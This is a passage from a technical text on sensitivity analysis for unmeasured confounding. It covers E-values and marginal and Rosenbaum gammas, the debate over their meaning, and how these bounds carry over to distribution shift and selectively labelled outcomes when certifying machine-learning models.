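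In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) apply the bound to a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as infants fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers had adjusted for income and education, among other things, but not for smoking. If smoking at most quadrupled the risk of death and was at most twice as common among the formula-feeding mothers, then $B = 8/5 = 1.6$. Dividing the estimate and its interval by $B$ gives a risk ratio of at least 2.43, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.4, so smoking within these limits cannot account for the result.

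### From two associations to one number

An analyst who chooses the two numbers can choose small ones and make any study look solid. VanderWeele and Ding's answer is to report what it would take to explain the result away, and to get a single number they set the two associations equal. With both equal to $E$, the bounding factor matches the observed risk ratio $RR$ when

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1}=RR \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E^2-2\,RR\,E+RR=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

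For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is $1.5+\sqrt{0.75}=2.37$. A confounder associated with both treatment and outcome by a factor of 2.37 each could explain the ratio away, but one whose associations are both weaker could not. For the infant deaths, the E-value is 7.26. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that the relation between the risk ratio and the E-value is far from linear near 1. A risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, which can make a very weak association look more robust than it is.

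For a protective treatment, with a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts the ratio. The analyst can also choose a target other than the null. To find how strong confounding would have to be to reduce a ratio of 3.9 to 1.5, the analyst divides 3.9 by 1.5 and applies the formula to the result, 2.6, which gives 4.6.

To account for sampling error, analysts also calculate an E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. For the infant deaths, that limit is 1.8 and its E-value is 3.0. If the interval already includes 1, the E-value for the limit is 1, because no confounding is needed to make the interval include 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with event rates of 30% and 20%, the one-sided limit of about 1.25 has an E-value of about 1.8, compared with 2.37 for the estimate.

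VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, prove a guarantee for the second figure, the E-value for the confidence limit. In at least 95% of repeated samples, if both of the confounder's associations are smaller than this E-value, adjusting for the confounder would leave the association between treatment and outcome in the same direction. The lower limit exceeds the ratio that an infinitely large study would observe in fewer than 5% of samples. In the other samples, a bounding factor smaller than the limit is also smaller than that ratio, so dividing the ratio by the factor gives a result above 1. They prefer this guarantee to a confidence interval for the E-value itself because the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about the treatment.

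E-values and p-values can rank studies differently. VanderWeele and Ding compare two results on breastfeeding. For childhood leukaemia, the risk ratio was 0.80 and the p-value was below 0.001. For ovarian cancer in mothers, the risk ratio was 0.5 and the p-value was 0.006. The evidence of an association was stronger for leukaemia. But the E-values for the confidence limits were 1.4 for leukaemia and 1.8 for ovarian cancer, so weaker confounding could shift the leukaemia confidence interval to include a risk ratio of 1.

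The E-value works best for a yes-or-no outcome and a risk ratio. Other outcomes need a conversion, and an improvised one can produce widely different values. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates offline reinforcement learning, which learns a treatment policy from past records, on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Because it had no risk ratio, the paper divided the estimated improvement by its standard error and took the exponential of the result. For one way of scoring outcomes, the E-value was 18 when the data were counted as three independent units and 302 when they were counted as fifteen. The paper presents these figures as a warning that high E-values can mislead. The conversion is part of the problem, because an estimate divided by its standard error grows with the amount of data even if the effect stays the same, so the resulting E-value reflects statistical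 significance more than tolerance to confounding.

### The same tipping point as the marginal gamma

For a yes-or-no outcome without recorded covariates, the marginal sensitivity model gives a tipping point equal to the risk ratio, as the 30% and 20% data illustrated. The general case takes a few lines. Let a fraction $e$ of people get the treatment, and let the event rates be $p_1$ with it and $p_0$ without it. The model lets the event rate among the untreated, had they got the treatment, be as low as $p_1/\Lambda$. It lets the rate among the treated, had they gone without, be as high as $\Lambda p_0$. The conclusion fails when the two overall rates meet:

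$$e\,p_1+(1-e)\frac{p_1}{\Lambda} \;=\; (1-e)\,p_0+e\,\Lambda p_0 .$$

The left side is $\frac{p_1}{\Lambda}(e\Lambda+1-e)$ and the right side is $p_0(e\Lambda+1-e)$. The bracket cancels, and $\Lambda = p_1/p_0$.

This holds only if the weights can add up to the size of the group. When people with the event count for less, people without it have to count for more, and under the model they can count for at most $\Lambda$ times as many untreated people as usual. That requires $1-p_1/\Lambda \le \Lambda(1-p_1)$, which at $\Lambda=p_1/p_0$ reduces to $p_1+p_0\le 1$. The other group gives the same condition. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, the condition fails, and repeating the calculation with non-events in place of events gives a tipping point of $(1-p_0)/(1-p_1)$.

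The link with the E-value comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of treatment for people at level $u$ of the hidden variable, divided by the overall odds, equal the share of treated people at that level divided by the share of untreated people at it. So $RR_{EU}$ is the largest value of the same ratio that the marginal model bounds. A marginal gamma of 1.5 and an E-value of 2.37 are two points on one curve, which consists of all the pairs that could just explain away a risk ratio of 1.5:

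| Link with treatment, $RR_{EU}$ | Link with outcome, $RR_{UD}$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | unlimited |
| 1.6 | 9 |
| 1.75 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 2 |

The marginal tipping point is the first row, where nobody without the trait has the event. The E-value is the row where the two associations are equal. A study that reports an E-value of 2.37 is therefore no more robust than one that reports a marginal gamma of 1.5.

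The two measures diverge when events are common. Event rates of 90% among the treated and 60% among the untreated also give a risk ratio of 1.5 and an E-value of 2.37, but the marginal tipping point is $0.4/0.1=4$. Suppose the treatment has no effect and the hidden trait is being certain to have the event. Carriers are then 1.5 times as common among the treated as among the untreated, but non-carriers are only a quarter as common (10% against 40%). The marginal model limits both ratios, whereas $RR_{EU}$ measures only the first.

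Rosenbaum's gamma can be much larger than either. In an example from VanderWeele and colleagues, gamma is 5.4, although carriers of the hidden trait are only 2.33 times as likely as non-carriers to be treated. They prefer risk ratios mainly because a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will think a study is more robust than it is. *A Risk-Ratio-Based Marginal Sensitivity Model for Causal Effects in Observational Studies* (2023) similarly changes the marginal model to compare probabilities of treatment instead of odds.

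### Is it only the risk ratio again?

The most common complaint about the E-value is that it adds no information to the observed risk ratio, which is the only input to its formula. The formula doesn't account for which confounders are likely, how common they are or how they relate to the covariates already adjusted for. Kaufman (2020) calls the E-value a sensitivity analysis "dumbed down to a single number". Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, report that its critics, including Greenland himself and Charles Poole, agree that it adds nothing new.

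VanderWeele and colleagues accept the arithmetic but reply that the scale still matters. They argue that a p-value is often just a transformation of an estimate and its confidence interval, and people use it because they can't do the conversion in their heads. They imagine two studies with the same risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals starting at 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat the two as similar evidence, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49. A confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.49 is a good deal rarer than one with associations of 1.24.

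That is a fair defence of the transformation, but the reader must still judge what is rare. As VanderWeele and colleagues say, an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for death from any cause than for suicide, which has known risk factors with risk ratios of 5 or even 10. How reassuring an E-value is also depends on which covariates the study adjusted for. Two studies may both have an E-value of 2.5, though one adjusted for income, wealth, occupation and schooling and the other only for a college degree. The first is more robust, because a confounder would have to reach 2.5 independently of all four covariates.

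This objection applies to every tipping point. Without covariates, the marginal gamma is the risk ratio, and the classifier's tipping point of 2 is just its 10% limit divided by its 5% error rate. None of these numbers shows how large a violation is likely to be. The E-value discards somewhat more information than the others, since it is the same for event rates of 90% and 60% as for rates of 30% and 20%. With covariates, a gamma analysis also uses how well they predict the outcome.

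VanderWeele has also replied that anyone who rejects the E-value on such grounds would have to reject Cornfield's argument about smoking too. This seems right about the formula, because the two rest on nearly the same inequality. But Cornfield's group also had a ninefold risk ratio, a particular rival explanation to test, and other kinds of evidence. A paper that reports a risk ratio of 1.3 and an E-value of 1.92 without naming a confounder uses the inequality without any of that support.

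One could instead put the missing knowledge into the calculation. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) keeps the E-value as a threshold and reports the posterior probability that confounding exceeds it. That probability is closer to what a reader wants to know, but calculating it requires a prior distribution for the strength of an unmeasured confounder, and the study's data can do little to correct a bad prior.

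### "Minimum strength", and who carries the confounder

VanderWeele and Ding define the E-value as the "minimum strength of association" that a confounder would need with both treatment and outcome. Critics object that this is misleading, because one association can be weaker than the E-value if the other is stronger. The table above supports this objection. A trait only 1.6 times as common among the treated can explain away a risk ratio of 1.5 if it multiplies the risk of the outcome by nine. A reader who dismisses every confounder with either association below 2.37, the E-value for that risk ratio, would overlook this trait.

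The E-value's formal definition is sound. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) describes it as the smallest possible value of the larger of the two associations, and VanderWeele and Ding themselves say that if one is smaller, the other must be larger. The problem is the short wording, which an analyst can correct by printing the curve or a few rows of it. The objection does not apply to the marginal gamma in the same way. The gamma's tipping point, where the constraint does not bind, is a true minimum for one association, so no confounder whose association with treatment is weaker than 1.5 can explain away the ratio.

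A more serious objection concerns the step $p=1$ in the derivation. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* that the bounding formula still makes an assumption about how common the confounder is, and an extreme one, since every treated person must carry it. For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value corresponds to a confounder carried by all of the treated and 42% of the untreated.

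Less extreme traits need much stronger associations. If 10% of the untreated carry the trait, the two associations must both be 3.5 to produce a ratio of 1.5, which means that 35% of the treated carry it. If only 1% of the untreated carry it, then in the 30% and 20% data it would have to be more than thirteen times as common among the treated, even if every carrier had the event.

VanderWeele and colleagues concede that the E-value in effect assumes the least favourable distribution of the confounder. They say it is exceedingly conservative, and perhaps best avoided, when the analyst knows that the confounder is rare. They defend using it for unknown confounders because nobody knows what prevalence to enter for them. MacLehose and colleagues, whom Sjölander and Greenland quote, reject that use too. They call it "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia" when nobody suspects a confounder, because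 they say epidemiology has no record of a plausible association being completely refuted by the late discovery of one. They also think it irresponsible to ignore what is known about confounders that people do suspect.

The critics have the better case on suspected confounders, because a rough prevalence is usually available and can change the answer a lot, as the 10% example shows. For unsuspected confounders, the bound still serves Cornfield's purpose of establishing how strong a rival explanation must be. The critics' objection applies only to the E-value. Under a finite marginal gamma, everyone has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, which rules out a trait that all the treated share and some of the untreated lack. Marginal gamma makes a different extreme assumption, that the hidden variable determines the outcome.

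The extreme case might also have been impossible for some data, which would make the E-value too low. Sjölander (2020) showed in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* that the two associations can take any values from 1 upwards, independently of each other and of the observed data. An analyst therefore need not check whether a guess is compatible with the study.

Sjölander also found that the bound is sometimes needlessly wide. If 90% of people get the treatment and the event rates are 99% among the treated and 90% among the untreated, the data alone imply that the true risk ratio is at least 0.9. With both associations set to 10, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.21. But he proves that the bound is exact whenever $B$ is no larger than $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the event rate among the untreated. At the E-value, $B$ equals the observed risk ratio, which cannot exceed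 $1/p_0$ because no event rate exceeds 100%. The bound is therefore always exact at the E-value, so a confounder of that strength could produce the whole association, whatever the data.

### Many weak confounders

Sjölander's result settles what is logically possible, so the remaining dispute is about what is likely. Ioannidis and others argued that a high E-value gives little assurance when there are dozens of unknown confounders, because their combined effect can be large even if each is modest. Greenland made the seemingly opposite complaint that a low E-value can make a study look weaker than it is, because adjusting for strong covariates such as age and sex may already have removed much of the confounding from unmeasured confounders.

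Both can be right about the same data. For example, suppose that ten independent hidden traits each raise the risk by a quarter, and that each is carried by half of the untreated and 55% of the treated. A person with all ten has $1.25^{10}=9.3$ times the risk of a person with none, and people with all ten are $1.1^{10}=2.6$ times as common among the treated. Both figures exceed 2.37, the E-value for a risk ratio of 1.5, so by that measure the traits might explain the ratio away. They inflate it by only 12%, and the true ratio is 1.34. The two associations in the E-value are defined by extreme combinations such as having all ten traits, even though only about one untreated person in a thousand has them all.

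Sjölander and Greenland demonstrated the effect with records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. The treatment was use of anti-inflammatory painkillers other than aspirin in the year before diagnosis, and the outcome was a later diagnosis of depression, anxiety or stress. They pretended that the 14 recorded covariates were the only confounders and took the fully adjusted risk ratio of 1.15 as the truth. They then hid some or all of the covariates to see what an analyst without them would find.

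With all 14 covariates left out of the analysis, the risk ratio was 1.24, a bias of 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. The covariates' actual combined associations, computed from models fitted to the data, were 9.93 with treatment and 261 with the outcome. The 261 is essentially the product of 14 separate ratios, the largest of which, for age, is below 3. With these values, the bounding factor gives a lower limit of 0.13 for the true risk ratio, which is too low to be useful. After adjustment for the five most influential covariates, the bias was under 1%, but the lower limit was still 0.70, and it did not pass 1 until 11 of the 14 were included.

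An analyst who assumes that hidden associations must be smaller than 1.79, because 1.79 seems large, would be wrong by a wide margin. But the enormous size of the associations doesn't make the study worthless. The extreme values come from a single dataset and from fitted models in which the covariates' effects multiply, so other studies will give different figures. The mechanism, however, requires only several confounders whose extreme combinations are rare.

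VanderWeele and colleagues had answered the point about many confounders in two ways. One was to advise that analysts should perhaps not use the data if the unmeasured confounders could plausibly raise the risk fivefold beyond the recorded covariates. Sjölander and Greenland disagree, and their own example supports them, since the advice would discard a study with a bias of 7%. However, a real analyst would not know that the bias was 7%, and with confounders that strong it could have been large.

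The other answer was that adjusting for a coarser version of the confounder may be enough. In their example, the hidden variable is a count that averages 2 among the treated and 1.5 among the untreated. Its association with treatment is infinite, because the ratio of its frequency among the treated to its frequency among the untreated grows without limit as the count rises. Its association with the outcome is 55.6. Leaving the count out inflates the risk ratio by about 5%. Adjusting for just five categories of it (0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more) would bring the risk ratio within 1% of the true one, and the categories' associations with treatment and outcome are only 2.17 and 1.55. One can therefore read the E-value as a condition on any coarse version of the confounders that would bring the estimate within a few percent of the truth. Sjölander and Greenland grant that this may justify taking comfort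 from modest E-values. But they doubt, with good reason, that practitioners can guess the associations for a hypothetical coarse version of variables they never measured.

The problem with many confounders affects any measure defined by the most extreme individual, including both gammas. In the ten-trait example, people with none of the traits are 2.9 times as common among the untreated as among the treated, so the marginal gamma is at least 2.9. That is far above the tipping point of 1.5, although the bias is still 12%. A bound on the average departure, as in the f-sensitivity models, gives less weight to rare combinations of traits.

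The two sides disagree less about when to use the E-value than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) say that even a large E-value may not provide much evidence of causation when a study leaves out several confounders. They think the E-value is most helpful when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the study has adjusted for all the known confounders and only an unknown one could remain. Sjölander and Greenland agree in principle but think such situations are very uncommon in epidemiology, where studies nearly always leave out something about habits, income or genes. For a single suspected confounder, they would use the E-value as a first check. If it is large, the analyst can move on to other problems. Otherwise, the confounder needs its own analysis, with a realistic prevalence.

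## Turning a bound on confounding into a bound on shift

The measures described so far compare people who got a treatment with people who did not. For a classifier, selection into the test data can replace treatment, and a bound on unexplained selection then becomes a bound on the likelihood ratio between deployment and test data. The algebra is easy, but justifying the size of the bound is harder and depends on why the deployment and test cases differ.

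### From selection to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the test data are a selected part of the population that a model will serve. Let $x$ stand for a case's recorded covariates, $y$ for its outcome, and $S=1$ for selection into the test data. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, let selection depend on the recorded covariates in any way but limit how much more it can depend on the outcome:

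$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_s}\;\le\;\frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)}{P(S=1\mid x)}\;\le\;\Gamma_s .$$

They call this conditional gamma-biased sampling. They write the factor as plain $\Gamma$, but the subscript keeps this sampling gamma apart from Rosenbaum's. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P_{\text{deployment}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{P(S=1\mid x)}{P(S=1\mid x,y)},$$

so the likelihood ratio given the covariates lies between the same two limits.

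In a hypothetical population of 1,000 patients with identical records, 200 develop a complication. A hospital's test data include 50 of these 200 patients and 400 of the 800 without the complication. The overall chance of selection is 45%, which is 1.8 times the 25% chance for patients with the complication. The complication rate is 20% in the population, which is also 1.8 times the 11.1% rate in the test data. Sahoo and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any shift that keeps the ratio within these limits could have come from selection of this kind, provided that no input is too much rarer in deployment than in the test data.

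The marginal sensitivity model bounds odds, while this definition bounds probabilities. The odds version gives the likelihood ratio between cases left out of the test data and cases included in them. In the example, 150 of the 550 patients left out (27.3%) have the complication, and the likelihood ratio and the ratio of odds are both 2.45. An analyst should therefore use odds if the model will be used only on cases outside the test data, and probabilities if it will be used on the whole population. The two versions give nearly the same result when the test data are a small part of the population.

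### The worst-case loss, and a version that a computer can minimize

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, such as the squared error, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. To find the highest average loss that a given $\Gamma_s$ allows, the analyst looks at all the outcomes that can occur with the same covariates. The outcomes with the largest losses get the weight $\Gamma_s$ and the others get $1/\Gamma_s$. The weights average to 1 only if the heavily weighted outcomes make up a share of $1/(1+\Gamma_s)$, which is the same cut-off as in Dorn and Guo's sharp bounds. (One sentence in the proof by Sahoo and colleagues swaps the two weights, but the formula beside it is right.)

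If the loss is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 9, the average loss is 4. At $\Gamma_s=2$, the worst case doubles the weight on 9 and halves the weights on 0 and 3, which raises the average to $(0.5\times0+0.5\times3+2\times9)/3=6.5$.

A developer who wants to train a model against this worst case has a difficulty, because the cut-off between large and small losses changes whenever the model changes. Sahoo and colleagues solve it with a result that Rockafellar and Uryasev proved for financial risk. They add a second quantity $a$ to the ordinary loss $L$ and minimize

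$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_s}\,L+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma_s}\Big)a+\Big(\Gamma_s-\frac{1}{\Gamma_s}\Big)\max(L-a,\,0).$$

The average of this expression is smallest when $a$ equals the right cut-off, and that minimum average is the worst-case loss. With losses of 0, 3 and 9 and $a=3$, the three terms average 2, 1.5 and 3, which add up to 6.5. Setting $a$ to 0 or 12 gives a total of 8.

Training can therefore adjust the predictions and the cut-offs together, using only the biased data. Sahoo and colleagues use one neural network for each. They stop training early, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has no losses left to reweight. The method gives extra weight to cases with large losses, whereas methods that guard against corrupted data usually reduce their influence. A developer has to decide whether shift or corrupted data is more likely, since protecting against one can leave the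 model more exposed to the other.

If the model is flexible enough that its prediction can be set separately for each input, the best robust model is the same whatever the mix of inputs in deployment. But a certificate for a finished model depends on that mix, because its worst-case error is an average over inputs. The analyst therefore has to weight each input by how common it is in deployment relative to the test data.

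### Hospital stays and health surveys

Sahoo and colleagues first tried the method on 19,571 intensive-care patients from the public MIMIC-III database, predicting length of stay in days from 20 measurements and personal characteristics recorded in the first 24 hours. They used 7,045 patients for training, 4,697 for validation and 7,829 for testing. They then biased the training and validation groups by resampling, but left the test group unchanged. One version of the resampling made common lengths of stay even more common, and the other favoured rare ones.

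As $\Gamma_s$ rose, the robust model's squared error increased on data with the training bias and fell on the original mix. A model trained with an unconditional bound, which also limits how far selection can depend on the inputs, improved only modestly on the original mix. At gammas of 2, 4, 8 and 16, its errors on both kinds of data were similar to those of an ordinarily trained model. The experiment shows that the method can improve accuracy on the target at the expense of accuracy on the biased data. But the resampling depended on the outcome alone, which is the kind of bias the method addresses.

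Their second study used a real difference between two US surveys from 2021. The Household Pulse Survey, run online by the Census Bureau, had 1,121,213 responses but a response rate of only 2–10%. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey, had 423,807 responses and a response rate of 44%. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on the online survey overestimated how common mental illness was. Sahoo and colleagues trained models on 403,636 online responses to predict a 0–12 score for anxiety and depression from 44 personal and state-level covariates, then tested them on the telephone survey.

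Raising $\Gamma_s$ increased the loss on the online survey. It reduced the loss on the telephone survey up to a point, after which that loss rose too. For linear models, the conditional method with weights for the covariate mix did better than the unconditional method at every gamma. For neural networks, it did better with or without the weights, as the theory predicts for flexible models.

This is better evidence than the hospital study because nobody designed the shift, but it does not isolate selection bias. The 2021 telephone survey did not collect the score, so the researchers estimated it from a related question, using a conversion learned from 2018 respondents in three states and Guam. People may also describe their mental health differently to an interviewer than on a web form. Some of the gap between the surveys may therefore come from measurement, although the method treats all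 of it as selection. Only the telephone results show which gamma worked best, and Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of gamma a key limitation of their work.

### Conditional and unconditional bounds

The unconditional version replaces $P(S=1\mid x)$ in the definition with the overall chance of selection, $P(S=1)$, so it limits the joint likelihood ratio of inputs and outcomes. At a gamma of 1, it allows no shift, while the conditional version allows any change in the input distribution and so reduces to covariate shift.

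Sahoo and colleagues use a small example to show why they prefer the conditional version for training. A covariate is 1 in three-quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. The outcome is 10 or −10 when the covariate is 1 and 4 or −4 when it is 0, and in both groups it is positive two-thirds of the time. Ordinary training predicts the group averages, 3.33 and 1.33. If positive outcomes may be overrepresented, it is safer to move both predictions towards zero. The conditional method does this, and both predictions reach zero at a gamma of 1.5.

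The unconditional method never changes the prediction for the second group. Errors are larger in the first group, so the worst permitted distribution makes that group as common as possible and does not shift the outcomes in the second. At a gamma of 1.5, the predictions are 1.0 and 1.33, which is the wrong order. The extra protection against changes in the mix of groups doesn't help, because the model can already predict separately for each group.

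In a certificate, unlike in training, an unconditional bound is useful for covering changes in the inputs that nobody has measured. But it cannot use what the analyst does know. Suppose a customer's photographs include 20% night scenes, compared with 10% in the running example's test data. Night scenes then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which is the classifier's unconditional tipping point, so the bound allows no further shift. But reweighting the known error rates for night and day gives an error of only 7.8%. Conditional on the time of day, the customer can therefore tolerate a further unexplained shift of 10/7.8, or about 1.29.

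The better choice depends on whether the analyst has unlabelled deployment data. If so, the analyst can correct for the shift in the recorded inputs and bound only the remaining shift. Without such data, a conditional bound leaves the input shift uncontrolled.

### When the inputs settle the errors

A conditional bound can leave out a lot. In an extreme case, a model's errors depend only on its inputs, so it is always right or always wrong on any given input. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the error rate does not change, however large the conditional gamma is.

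This follows from the worst-case weights. If the model errs on an input with probability $p$, the worst error probability at that input is

$$\min\left(\Gamma_s\,p,\;\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\Gamma_s}\right),$$

where the second term applies when errors are too common for all of them to get the full weight. For $p=0$ the result is 0 and for $p=1$ it is 1, whatever the gamma. The classifier's 5% error rate and 10% limit can then go with very different tolerances:

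| How the 5% of errors arise | Worst-case error, same inputs | Conditional tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of error on every photograph | $5\%\times\Gamma_s$ | 2 |
| 4% of photographs always wrong, the other errors spread evenly | $4\%+1\%\times\Gamma_s$ | 6 |
| 5% of photographs always wrong, the rest always right | 5% | none |

Image classification is often close to the last row. A clear photograph of a dog has one right label, and a fixed classifier always gives the same photograph the same answer. Conditional on the complete photograph, the classifier would therefore have unlimited tolerance. The customer with 30% night scenes would still see an error rate of 10.6%, because all the danger comes from input shift, which the bound leaves out.

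Recording more about each case can therefore raise a conditional tipping point without making the model safer. In a causal study, covariates that predict the outcome well do increase tolerance, because the mix of covariates is known from the study population. For a certificate, that mix is unknown unless the analyst observes deployment inputs.

One remedy is to condition on a few features whose frequency the analyst can measure in deployment, such as the time of day, and treat every other difference between photographs as unrecorded. The bound then also limits shifts towards images that are blurred or show unusual breeds, for example. If the share of night scenes is unchanged, the tipping point for the example classifier is again 2.

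The unlimited tolerance in the last row also does not cover any change in the correct labels. If a company redefines one of its categories, some photographs will have labels that they never had in the test data. The likelihood ratio for those labels is infinite, so no finite gamma covers the change.

### Outcomes seen only for the cases someone selected

The transfer is most natural when people made the selection. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it grants the loan and the applicant accepts, and a hospital learns whether a patient had an infection only if a doctor orders the test. In such cases, which researchers call the selective labels problem, outcomes are missing for some of the people the model will assess, and the decision-makers may have used information that nobody recorded.

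Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, place the bound on the outcome instead of the decision. In the lending case, they assume that the unknown default rate among unfunded applicants with covariates $x$ lies between $\underline{\Gamma}\mu(x)$ and $\overline{\Gamma}\mu(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the default rate among funded applicants with the same covariates. If one-third of a group got loans, 2% of those borrowers defaulted and $\overline{\Gamma}$ is 2, the default rate for the whole group could be as high as $\tfrac13\times2\%+\tfrac23\times4\%\approx3.3\%$.

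Their reason is that few analysts can say how hidden information affected a judge's or doctor's past choices. A loan also requires two decisions, the bank's and the applicant's. An applicant may turn down an offer because another bank made a better one, which the first bank's records would not show. An outcome bound avoids having to describe these decisions. The mathematics is still close to that of the marginal sensitivity model. A marginal gamma of $\Lambda$ on the odds of funding implies that the default rates of similar funded and unfunded applicants differ by at most a factor of $\Lambda$.

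Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They trained a simple credit score on funded applications and asked how well it would perform on all applications, funded or not. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones.

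With no hidden difference, the score's mean squared error was 0.143. When unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.637 with no hidden difference, and could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 when unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default.

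The absolute errors look odd, because a score that assigned every funded applicant a 2% risk would have a squared error of about 0.02. The figures illustrate the method better than they describe a usable credit score.

The same study reports a tipping point for a claim about fairness. The score's squared error was about 24% higher for applicants below the median income than for those above it (0.169 against 0.136). The gap could vanish only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Even at 1.69, it would vanish only in the most favourable case, where the hidden risk raises the score's error among higher-income applicants but not among lower-income ones. The AUC hardly differed between the groups (0.603 for higher incomes and 0.616 for lower), and at a factor of 1.25 the groups' possible ranges overlapped almost completely.

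Allowing for hidden risk can also change which applications a bank funds. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score from the highest default rates that a factor of 2 allows. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

In this setting, data can sometimes replace part of the assumption. Suppose that a court assigns defendants to judges at random and one judge releases 80% of those assigned to her. Nobody knows how the other 20% would have behaved if released, but they can change the overall misconduct rate among her defendants by at most 20 percentage points. Because assignment is random, the same range applies to all defendants. Rambachan and colleagues also use stand-in outcomes, such as credit card default, that are available for people who never got the loan. No equivalent exists for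 a population that the model has not yet been applied to.

A comparison between two policies can tolerate more confounding than a claim about either one. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, point out that people whom neither policy selects cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients, and a model would also test 300, including 200 of the same people. Nobody knows the disease status of the 700 patients the doctors didn't test, so without further assumptions each policy's accuracy is uncertain by 70 percentage points. Subtracting one range from the other gives a 140-point range for the difference.

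But 600 of those patients would go untested under either policy, so both policies are equally right or wrong about them, whatever their status. Only the 100 patients whom the model alone would test add uncertainty. For each of them, one policy is right and the other wrong, so the range shrinks to 20 points. The improvement depends on the measure, and Guerdan and colleagues find none for the share of selected patients who turn out to be ill.

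*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to training scores that rank people for scarce help, such as housing. The score should predict what would happen to someone without help, but the records show this only for people who received none. If caseworkers gave housing to people with troubles the survey missed, those left without it were better off than their answers suggest. A score trained on them will then underestimate the risk to the people caseworkers were right to prioritize.

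Their method applies inverse propensity weighting to the people who received no help and trains the score against the worst weights that the marginal sensitivity model permits. As in Dorn and Guo's method, the weighted group must match the whole population in size and in its mix of covariates. Edmonds and colleagues measure the covariate mismatch by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so that they can allow a slight mismatch when the samples do not overlap perfectly. The method can also assume that the caseworkers' extra information improved their decisions on average.

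In tests on partly synthetic versions of public datasets, the method reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual risk, by up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods and 9.8% compared with the best existing one. The tests did not use real caseworkers' decisions. Sahoo and colleagues' bound limits a ratio of probabilities, although Edmonds and colleagues describe it as having the same odds-ratio form as theirs. The same gamma can therefore permit different shifts under the two methods.

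### The bounding factor for an unrecorded feature

The E-value's formula can also measure shift. The analysis below applies Ding and VanderWeele's bounding factor directly to error rates, with deployment in place of treatment and an error in place of the disease.

Suppose that the two populations differ only in some unrecorded feature, and that the model's error rate at each level of the feature is the same in both. Let $a$ be the largest factor by which any level of the feature is more common in deployment than in the test data, and let $b$ be the largest factor by which the error rate differs between levels. The error rate can then grow by at most $ab/(a+b-1)$. For the classifier's error to double from 5% to 10% through a feature with two equal associations, each must reach $2+\sqrt2=3.41$. Other pairs that could just double the error are:

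| How much more common in deployment | How much higher the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | unlimited |
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 3 |

The night scenes show why a certificate should give several of these pairs. They are three times as common in the customer's data as in the test data, and this ratio is below 3.41. But the classifier's error rate is 13.5 times as high at night as by day, and the customer's overall error rate exceeds the limit.

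As with confounders, the formula assumes the least favourable frequency. Two associations of 3.41 would double the error only if every deployment case and 29% of test cases had the feature. If only 10% of test cases have it, both associations must reach 4.70 to double the error, which means that 47% of deployment cases have it. An analyst with a particular feature in mind should use its actual frequency.

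Bounding the two associations separately, rather than using a single gamma, lets people who know the application discuss each one. For example, an engineer may know that no lighting condition multiplies the error rate by more than four, and a sales team may know that no customer has three times the usual share of dark images.

### What does not carry over

Every bound in this section assumes that the kinds of input seen in deployment also occur in the test data. If a customer starts sending thermal images and the test set had none, the likelihood ratio for those images is infinite and no reweighting of the test results can represent them. Causal inference similarly requires that everyone had some chance of either treatment. A researcher can check much of this in the data, but a developer may not see the new inputs until they arrive.

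The analyst can still allow for deployment cases unlike anything in the test data. If up to 2% of cases may be of this kind, then in the worst case the model gets all of them wrong. Errors on the remaining 98% can then use at most 8 percentage points of the 10% limit, which lowers the tolerable ratio from 2 to $0.08/(0.98\times0.05)$, or about 1.63.

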